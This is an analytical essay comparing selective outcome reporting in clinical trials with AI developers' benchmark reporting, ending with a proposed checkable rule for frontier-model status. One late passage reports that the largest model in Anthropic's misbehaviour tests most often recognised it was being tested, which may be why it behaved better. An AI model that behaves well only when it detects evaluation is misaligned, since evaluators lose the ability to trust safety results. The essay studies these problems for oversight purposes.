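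- **Patients.** Few trials stated that they excluded people whom the older drug had already failed to help. Including these people puts the older drug at a disadvantage from the start.
- **Endpoint.** A company whose drug causes little weight gain can choose a rival known to cause a lot, and then measure weight.
- **Margin.** Some trials aimed to show only that the sponsor's drug was about as good as the rival. Two of them set the bar at just over 60% of the rival's effect.

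Heres and colleagues stress that they couldn't prove any of these choices had changed a result. Most of the choices were subtle, and the team saw no deliberate attempt to mislead. Company trials were also often better run than independent ones, which tended to be small.

Some of the sponsors' drugs probably were better than their rivals. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which pooled 78 studies, found olanzapine more effective than four other drugs, including risperidone and quetiapine. Companies may also prefer to pay for trials they expect their drugs to win. But this can't explain why the winning drug changed with the sponsor.

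Declaring the plan in advance lets critics see the choice of comparison, but a company can still announce an unfair one, carry it out as described and report everything. The same would be true of an AI developer that announced in advance which models it would compare its own with. Heres and colleagues suggest letting the rival drug's manufacturer propose its dose and schedule. That seems sensible, because the manufacturer knows the drug best and has a strong reason to want a fair test.

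### What trial registries achieved

A trial registry is a public list where researchers record a trial and its planned outcomes, with a date on each entry. The main American one, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 an international committee of journal editors announced that its journals would publish trials only if they had been registered in advance. The next year, registrations rose by 73% in five months.

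Evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

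One explanation is that researchers could previously measure many things and present the best result as the main one. Of the 25 later trials, 12 showed a significant benefit on something other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been able to present those as the main results, about half of the later trials could have looked positive, close to the earlier rate.

But there were no unregistered trials after 2000 to compare with the registered ones, so anything else that changed around then could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher comparisons as the cause, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, but they don't claim that registration caused the change.

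Another reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, going by the start years that Kaplan and Irvin list. Many were probably already under way when researchers registered them. Registration could still have fixed the primary outcome before anyone saw the results, but it can't have affected how those trials began.

The antidepressant trials offer weak support for the idea that the drop in the heart trials came from declaring outcomes in advance and not from a general decline in new treatments. The FDA required companies to state their outcomes in advance for both the older and the newer antidepressants, and the share of trials it judged positive hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. The support is weak because companies testing antidepressants differ in many other ways from a public institute testing heart drugs.

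Registration probably helped, but it didn't stop outcome switching. Goldacre and colleagues still found it in trials published about ten years after the editors' rule. The switches could be detected from the registry entries, but in most cases nobody at the journal had acted on them. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and the trial's own plan. A researcher could then follow whichever set suited the results.

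A newer approach, called Registered Reports, removes much of the incentive to report selectively. A journal reviews the question and methods before the study starts and makes a preliminary decision on whether to publish, so researchers gain little from a more exciting result. By late 2021, according to Turner and colleagues, more than 300 journals in various fields offered Registered Reports, but few major medical journals did.

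### The law on reporting results

Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within one year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that the requirement applies whether the results are good or bad, and whether or not the product reaches the market.

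The law had a scoping problem much like the one with frontier models. For ten years people disagreed about which trials it covered, and early attempts to measure compliance included exempt trials. Regulations that took effect in 2017 tied the definition to particular registry entries, so for most trials outsiders can now tell from public data whether the law applies. A sponsor can't escape the law by entering the wrong information, because it is responsible for its own entries. One relevant entry remains confidential for commercial reasons, which leaves some cases unclear.

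The scope is also narrow. Most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov are exempt, including the earliest drug trials and studies that only observe patients, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, used the new definition to find all 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them and at any point for 64%, and the on-time share had stopped improving more than a year earlier. Companies did considerably better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31% reported on time.

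Trials without results in the registry have often reported them elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, some of which the law may not have covered. Only 46% had results in the registry, but 81% had reported them somewhere within five years, usually in a journal. But Turner and Chan found the distortions in journal articles, so an article is not a full substitute for results in the registry.

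DeVito and colleagues think the most likely reason for the poor compliance is that regulators weren't enforcing the law. The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day (RAPS, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*), so reporting a trial's results a year late could cost $3.65 million. But the FDA rarely issues even a formal warning. By April 2026, it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*.

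On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, reminding them of over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results and asking them to comply voluntarily. The law firm King & Spalding reports that results were missing for 29.6% of the trials the FDA had analysed. That is lower than the 36% in DeVito's study, but the FDA didn't disclose which period it had examined, so the difference may not reflect an improvement.

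The FDA gets much better information when a company wants to sell a drug. Its staff have the trial plan, compare it with the results and can refuse approval, so a company has little to gain by hiding a failed trial from them. Journals often had access to a plan too, but they seldom enforced it and lost nothing when an article departed from it. Under the reporting law, anyone can see online which results are late, but a sponsor that ignores the deadline has so far faced little risk of a penalty. A public record therefore seems to work best when someone is responsible for comparing it with the final report and a mismatch has consequences that matter to the company.

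## Selective reporting in machine learning

AI developers run many of the tests in their launch announcements themselves and choose which results to publish. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) finds that the scores of leading models come mostly from their own developers and independent checks follow weeks to months later. Medical researchers could measure selective reporting by comparing published articles with a regulator's files. Nobody outside the companies holds such files on AI models, so the evidence comes from leaderboard records, attempts to repeat published results, and cases in which a developer and an outsider tested the same model.

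### Choosing among runs

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models using votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Only the differences between scores matter, as with chess ratings. A model should win about 64% of its contests against a model scored 100 points lower, and about 51% against one scored 10 points lower.

Developers can also enter unreleased models under invented names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million contests and found that a few companies privately entered many versions of a model, then published a score only for the one they chose. Meta entered 27 versions in March 2025, just before it launched Llama 4, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google entered ten between January and March.

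Testing many versions and publishing only the best score raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. Suppose Meta's 27 versions had the same true score, and their measured scores varied by luck along a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one version would have a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 20 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 would do so is 1 − 0.9772^27, or 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores would be 2.0 standard deviations above the true score, so a developer that published only that score would gain 20 points without improving the model.

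| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Excess with noise of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

A standard deviation of 10 points is a realistic amount of noise. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between the two copies. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if those are the usual 95% margins. The team also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

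LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer who picks the best of many scores can gain from ordinary noise alone.

LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation. They report its result as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. To gain 100 points from ten versions, a developer would need scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the noise in Singh and colleagues' own experiment. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which matches the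 calculation above for a standard deviation of about 5. More votes mean less noise, so this estimate is compatible with a gain of 10 points for a model with fewer votes.

LMArena adds that the gain from private testing fades as new users vote. If a model is 20 points too high after 1,000 votes and then gets 9,000 more, the lucky votes are a tenth of the total and the excess falls to about two points. Private testing therefore has little effect on a ranking in the long run, but companies announce their rankings in launch week. LMArena promised that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it would mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

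In practice, versions also differ in quality, so choosing the best one is partly good product development. Suppose true quality and luck each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer of 27 versions will then score about 28 points above the average version, and about half of that gap will reflect true quality.

The dispute was also about fairness. Singh and colleagues say the testing policy was undisclosed and favoured a few large companies. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes with those companies and began the study after one of its models seemed to be getting too few contests. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as the system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

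In an earlier reply, the Arena stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed by the reply because it didn't address a point in the paper. Publishing only the released model's score doesn't remove the bias, which arises because the public sees the winner's score and not the others.

Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the public one, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. More votes could not have fixed this mismatch. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results.

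Developers can also train for the leaderboard, since those whose models frequently appear on it collect many of its prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't prove that a model would gain as much on the live site.

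### Choosing the comparison

The most thorough count of unfair comparisons is in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024), which reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids, such as those for air flowing over a wing. Conventional programs already solve these equations, and users can make them run faster by accepting less accuracy. A fair comparison therefore has to use an efficient conventional program and compare the two methods at either the same accuracy or the same running time. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional program, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules.

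McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger conventional program, which beat the machine-learning method in seven. One method that its inventors had reported as 12 times faster was at least 35 times slower. Another was faster, but by a factor of seven rather than the reported thousand.

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for results that researchers had left out. Researchers who use one popular technique, the physics-informed neural network, generally know that it is slower than conventional programs. Only five of 60 papers on the technique (8%) mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 (80%) of the 76 papers that claimed their method was faster. This exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because McGreivy and Hakim had selected those 76 for their speed comparisons. But only seven of the 60 mentioned relative speed anywhere, so readers would have seen far more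 reports of faster methods than of slower ones.

They blame both good intentions and bad incentives. Many of the researchers were looking for ways machine learning might help, didn't know the best conventional program, and worked in a field that rewards positive results. A company launching a product has even stronger incentives to report selectively, and it usually knows its rivals well.

OpenAI's launch post for Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, breaks the equal-conditions rule when it compares scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The post lists 99.9% for Astra, 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model remembers. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that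 Sol's score came from the test's standard harness. With the standard harness for both, Astra still leads Sol by a wide margin, 62.7% to 7.8%. TNW adds that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

The same post lists a score of 67.0 for Astra on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but gives no score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which leads that index with 70, according to TNW. Fable 5.1's score may not have existed when OpenAI compiled the table. OpenAI did include some results in which Astra trailed, such as its 61.2 against Fable 5.1's 65.7 on Artificial Analysis's general index.

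Google's October launch of Gemini 4 Argon had a similar gap, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run site. Argon led outright in 13 of the 19 rows of Google's chart. It also led an outside index by 1.9 points, but Google had left the runner-up off its chart.

A developer can avoid choosing rivals by comparing a new model with its predecessor, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, calls the model's launch page clear and specific but objects that nobody outside the company can check the comparison.

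Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) checked the main results tables of four developers, including DeepSeek, for seven tests of how well a model uses information at different places in a long document and seven tests of coding and working as an agent. The tables included none of the 28 possible results for the long-document tests, but 20 of the 28 for the coding and agent tests.

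When a results table has no score for a model, readers can't tell whether the developer ran the test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU and MATH-500, two older benchmarks where Indian models do best. The leading models have nearly reached the maximum score on both, which is a good reason to stop using them. But a developer could also drop a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons, and the table would look the same.

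### Choosing the conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems. No other model had solved more than about 2%. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, which created the test, measured its score at about 10%.

OpenAI had disclosed some of the test conditions. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the announcement that o3 reached 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a lot of computation on each problem. OpenAI's published results also included a lower score, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes. After the release, OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the public version for speed and real-world use, according to Dataconomy (2025).

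Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computation or a different set of problems. OpenAI's result may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Solving 25% of 180 problems means about 45 correct answers, so if the 290 included all 180, the same model under the same conditions would have scored at least 45/290, or 16%. The rest of the gap must come from the model and how OpenAI ran it, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

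The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the group behind the ARC-AGI tests also found that the released o3 did much worse than the December preview. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score of 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, with a tool for running code, while Epoch got 11% with its own harness.

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know the details. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on them, but readers of the December announcement would have wanted to know about its involvement.

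Unusual conditions can also make a score too low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise in July at GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on the puzzle games. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. When the record of the game grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

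ARC Prize, which owns the test, argues in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a minimal harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while a developer's own harness shows how well a model works with features designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and it is not obvious which is right.

Even the scores of a model that anyone can download vary by source. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which collects published results, found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.29 on the Multi-challenge benchmark in an Nvidia report but 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard.

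| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | Known or likely differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | About 10% | Over 25% | Computation, harness, model version, problems |
| o3-mini, FrontierMath | 11% | 32% | Harness, computation, problems |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Two memory settings |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% | Harness and reasoning effort |
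| GPT-OSS-120B, Multi-challenge | 45.34 | 58.29 | Unclear |

In four of the five cases, the higher score is more than 1.5 times the lower one. That gap is much larger than the gain from picking the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions, which would raise a model's expected win rate against an equal rival only from 50% to 53%.

Some of Astra's scores, and some of its rivals', changed during the launch. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found that Fable 5.1's score on the hardest part of FrontierMath had gone from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A later copy has 87.8% again. Such swings are easy because this part has few problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the total as 43, two of them public, so each of the 41 private problems is worth 2.4 points and the fall from 87.8% to 78% is a difference of four problems.

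Two of Anthropic's models gained on a health test, so not every change favoured OpenAI. OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few points with the version, the harness and the run, and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought last-minute changes were normal but wanted companies to explain what had changed whenever they revised a score. OpenAI already keeps a dated list of changes in Astra's system card.

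The launch post also says its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across different amounts of reasoning. With OpenAI's settings, ARC Prize's six scores for Astra ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the published figure matches the best of them. The highest effort scored 98.6%, the figure in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists. Reporting the best of several results is the same kind of selection as on the Arena, but here it was disclosed and made little difference.

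### When a low score is worth more

A developer wants high scores when it is selling a model, but it has a reason to want a low score if a high one would bring legal duties, expensive safeguards or a delay. Among 27 equally good versions, the highest score will be 20 points too high on average, and the lowest will be 20 points too low. By choosing which version's score to publish, the developer could move the result by about 40 points without misreporting any score.

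Changing the test conditions allows even more selective reporting. If a rule counted every model that scored at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 as frontier, Astra would qualify with OpenAI's harness but not with the standard one. Both scores are accurate, and ARC Prize measured both.

A test for dangerous abilities should measure the most a model can do, because an attacker can try many times and use good tools. A short time limit, missing tools or a harness that loses the model's notes will lower its score. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a target on each attempt. A test with one attempt per target will give a score of about 5%. With 20 independent attempts per target, the model will break into about 64% of targets (1 − 0.95^20). If safeguards are required above 50%, the model would need them only under the 20-attempt test.

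A model that fails a task once often fails it again for the same reason, so repeated attempts are not independent. SRE-Bench tests whether models can figure out how a program works without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the benchmark's tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If each attempt had independently had a 55.9% chance of success, the model would have solved 96% within four.

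A company can test too weakly without intending to deceive. OpenAI investigated Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score because it was embarrassingly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge is good news, so staff have less reason to suspect the harness. Risk scores can end up too low simply because staff are less likely to investigate them.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew out too little of their models' abilities in testing and published too little for outsiders to tell how much they had missed. It also complained that the companies often reported that their models did well on biology and hacking tests without explaining why these results indicated safety. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted important context,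 such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

Developers sometimes sell a stronger setting than the one they mainly test. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 but uses more computation in parallel to answer each question. According to 4o4-ai, a website that discusses the system card, OpenAI ran its default evaluations on ordinary GPT-5.5 and generally treated the safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro. That may be reasonable for the model's tendency to refuse requests, but it is riskier for dangerous abilities, since customers choose Pro for its greater capability.

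Low scores don't prove that anyone intended them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines how academic papers understate what AI can do, and mentions publication delays and limited access to models as possible reasons. It argues that if a paper doesn't say how researchers elicited a model's ability, its claim about that ability "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". Most academics understate AI's abilities without having a safety threshold to avoid, so a company's low score could have similarly innocent causes.

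Astra is evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion. OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its biology tests and declared the model Critical in hacking, although both choices made safeguards more likely. The Critical rating also has some marketing value. OpenAI's launch post mentions it just before a boast about a perfect score on ExploitBench, and companies that defend computer systems may want the strongest hacking model available. The two incentives therefore partly align for hacking ability, but they conflict more clearly for biological weapons, because few customers will pay for a model that helps novices make them.

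The best test of the suspicion would be to compare, across many models, the conditions behind advertised scores with the conditions in risk tests. If developers routinely allowed more attempts, more computation or better tools in the advertised tests, the case for bias would be strong. Most of the evidence so far comes from individual models, so it shows that both kinds of error happen but not how often.

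### How far the comparison with medicine holds

AI developers have much the same conflict of interest as drug companies, and may pay for the test themselves, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. But a drug company generally wants its drug to look effective and safe, whereas an AI developer may want the same ability to look strong in an advertisement and weak in a risk assessment. A regulator that corrected only for exaggeration would miss cases where developers understate what their models can do.

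AI developers also have many outcomes to choose from. OpenAI's launch post lists 40 results for Astra, twice the median number of effectiveness outcomes in the Danish trials that Chan and colleagues studied. The 40 include only published results, so without a record of every test OpenAI ran, nobody outside the company can calculate what share it left out.

That missing record is the biggest gap in the analogy. Turner and colleagues could measure the distortion in antidepressant trials because the FDA had files on all of them. Nobody can do the same for AI launches. Singh and colleagues came closest by finding the private models in the Arena's contests, but they couldn't see those models' final scores. The evidence from medicine is therefore good reason to expect selective reporting in AI, but we can't use its figures to estimate how large the effect is.

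AI models also change much faster than drugs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2026. By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. A developer that had committed to a fixed list of benchmarks a year earlier might report several that no longer showed which models were better. Benchmarks can also be faulty. In June 2026, Epoch corrected or removed problems after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath. Replacing a benchmark after seeing the results is therefore less suspicious than switching a trial's primary outcome, provided the developer explains the change.

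Unlike a drug in a trial, a model can be trained on the test questions. To guard against this, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from software flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, so the fall doesn't measure how much the models had memorised. Still, declaring a public test in advance could make training on the questions a bigger problem, because the developer would know exactly what to train for.

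McGreivy and Hakim still recommend registering machine-learning experiments in advance and adopting Registered Reports. Their reasoning applies best to the parts of a test that training can't exploit, such as the number of attempts, the computing budget and the choice of rivals for comparison. A developer that fixes these in advance can't adjust them after seeing the scores.

Outsiders can repeat many AI tests quickly, which is a great advantage over medicine. Epoch published its results for o3 two days after the model's release. ARC Prize's best run of Astra with the standard harness cost about $26,000, which is a lot for a volunteer but very little compared with a clinical trial. Repeating a test many times also reduces the role of luck in a score, which weakens the best-of-many effect, but it doesn't correct for a badly chosen harness.

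These checks work much better against exaggeration than against understatement. Epoch ran the released o3 on the same kind of problems and showed that it scored well below 25%. An outsider who suspects that a model has more knowledge of weapons than its system card indicates usually tests a public version trained to refuse such questions. For a closed model, only the developer can provide a version without the refusals.

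## Criteria for frontier status that an outsider could check

Developers will continue to hold most of the evidence about their models, including the versions without refusals that outsiders need to test dangerous abilities. A checkable rule therefore has to specify what a developer hands over, who receives it and when. The rule in the table combines lessons from the failures in the disputed cases, the drug trials and the benchmark results. No government or company has proposed it in this form. The numbers below are illustrative, and a regulator could change them without changing how the rule works.

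| What the rule requires | The failure it answers |
|---|---|
| A public rule, with test conditions, before testing starts | xAI made an exception for a coding model a week after publishing its limit |
| A comparison set that an outsider draws up on fixed dates | OpenAI measured GPT-4.5 against its own newest reasoning models |
| The same benchmarks for every model | A developer can leave out the one subject in which its model leads |
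| Three triggers (compute, general ability, dangerous ability), any one of which is enough | Each measure misses models that another would catch |
| Frontier status by default, until the developer proves otherwise | Under the Seoul commitments, nobody has the authority to contradict a developer |
| A register of all large models, with reasons for any judged non-frontier | Outsiders can't count the models a company quietly leaves out |
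| A report of every test run and its settings | OpenAI and Epoch AI got very different scores for o3, and outsiders couldn't fully explain the gap |
| A named outside checker who can overrule the developer | Medical journals often had access to trial plans but seldom enforced them |
| An expiry date for every threshold | A compute line from 2023 now misses leading models |

### Could one number do the job?

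A single published number would be much simpler, and OpenAI has proposed perplexity. Pachocki (2026) proposes using it to inform shared safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They aimed to control the pace of AI rather than define "frontier", but both tasks need a measure that ranks different companies' models correctly.

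A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. If it gives the token that actually follows a probability of one in four, as a geometric average over the text, its perplexity is four. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of one. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better for both.

Loss sums up a broad range of abilities, and models don't max it out as they do benchmarks. A developer can also measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning begins. That makes it the earliest available warning that a model will be unusually capable.

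But an outsider could not yet audit OpenAI's proposal. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance or what the consequence of a breach would be.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss figures and listing three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their index scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

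The choice of measure could easily change which models count as frontier. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. The loss of o3 is only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, so by that measure GPT-4o was about a month behind. On Anthropic's index, GPT-4o was 22 points behind. If that index rises about as fast as Epoch AI's, which rises 14 points a year, the gap is more than a year and a half. A rule covering every model within a year of o3 would therefore include GPT-4o if it used loss, but not if it used Anthropic's index.

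Since February 2026 OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster than before, while the capability index has sped up much less. The same drop in loss therefore means different amounts of progress in different years. Mowshowitz adds that scores depend on how a developer splits text into tokens, which makes models from different families hard to compare. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test set, drawn from its own code, is small.

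Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could game the measure. A developer could make its loss look worse by changing how it ends pretraining, by adding a second training objective or by leaving the test text in an unfamiliar format. These changes needn't weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss, so cheating would cost the developer almost nothing. To look weak on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse model or misreport its scores, and an auditor has a better chance of catching misreported scores.

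The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan accepts. The largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

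Kaplan is more convincing, at least on whether loss is enough by itself. He proposes tracking it together with finished models' general ability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. For frontier status, loss would work best as an early filing. A developer could report it confidentially at the end of pretraining, alongside the figures for its earlier models, and if it had dropped suddenly, the checker would know to examine that model soon.

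### Three ways to qualify

Under the proposed rule, a model is frontier if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^25 FLOP to make it, counting the computation that went into synthetic training data;
- it matches the best released model of a year earlier on a general capability index;
- it reaches a preset score on a test of a dangerous ability, such as hacking, helping with biological weapons or automating AI research.

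The compute condition has to be this low because models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP have advanced the frontier. In a disclosure that accompanied Kaplan's article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that these included some of the Claude models released in 2026, most of which took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often much less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figures include reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models could still be above 10^26 FLOP. Even so, the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws clearly misses some of the models it was meant to cover. Kaplan thinks that a developer with no limits on its own pace might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold in a single run.

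Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 training FLOPs for large developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, although a company of Anthropic's size can easily afford to comply.

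The lower threshold will also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 27 months. The rule therefore makes each threshold expire after one year and states that its aim is to keep covering models of the same ability. At that rate, each year's compute threshold should be about 35% of the previous year's to meet this aim. A regulator that wanted a different figure would have to publish evidence that the rate of efficiency improvement had changed, or acknowledge that it was changing the aim.

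As the threshold falls and training runs grow, many harmless models will qualify as frontier, so there has to be a way for models to lose that status, though not just because a rival releases a better one. A model that qualifies only by compute could lose it as soon as the checker agrees that tests have found no dangerous ability. A model that qualifies by general ability should keep it for at least its first year of wide use, because nobody can test for a danger that nobody has thought of. A model with a dangerous ability keeps it until its developer shows that the test result was wrong.

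This still includes more models than necessary by design, but the first round of tests can be cheap. Giving 500 models a year ten short tests each, at $5,000 per test, would cost $25 million. That is a quarter of what Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 for a single training run of 10^26 FLOP. Only the few models whose first results looked worrying would need more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or weeks of expert hacking.

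### Fixing the comparison in advance

For the general-ability condition, the checker would publish a list of released models every January and July, with each model's version, score and test settings. A new model would have to match the top score on the list from a year before its developer registered it. A year is a meaningful gap, since Epoch AI estimates that a year's progress at the top is about as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

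Suppose a developer registers a model in July 2026 and releases it in January 2027. The model is compared with the best model of July 2025, from 18 months before release instead of 12. The rule will therefore cover a few more models than a strict one-year window would. But the developer knows the standard while it is still training the model, and it can't avoid the rule by delaying release until rivals have better models.

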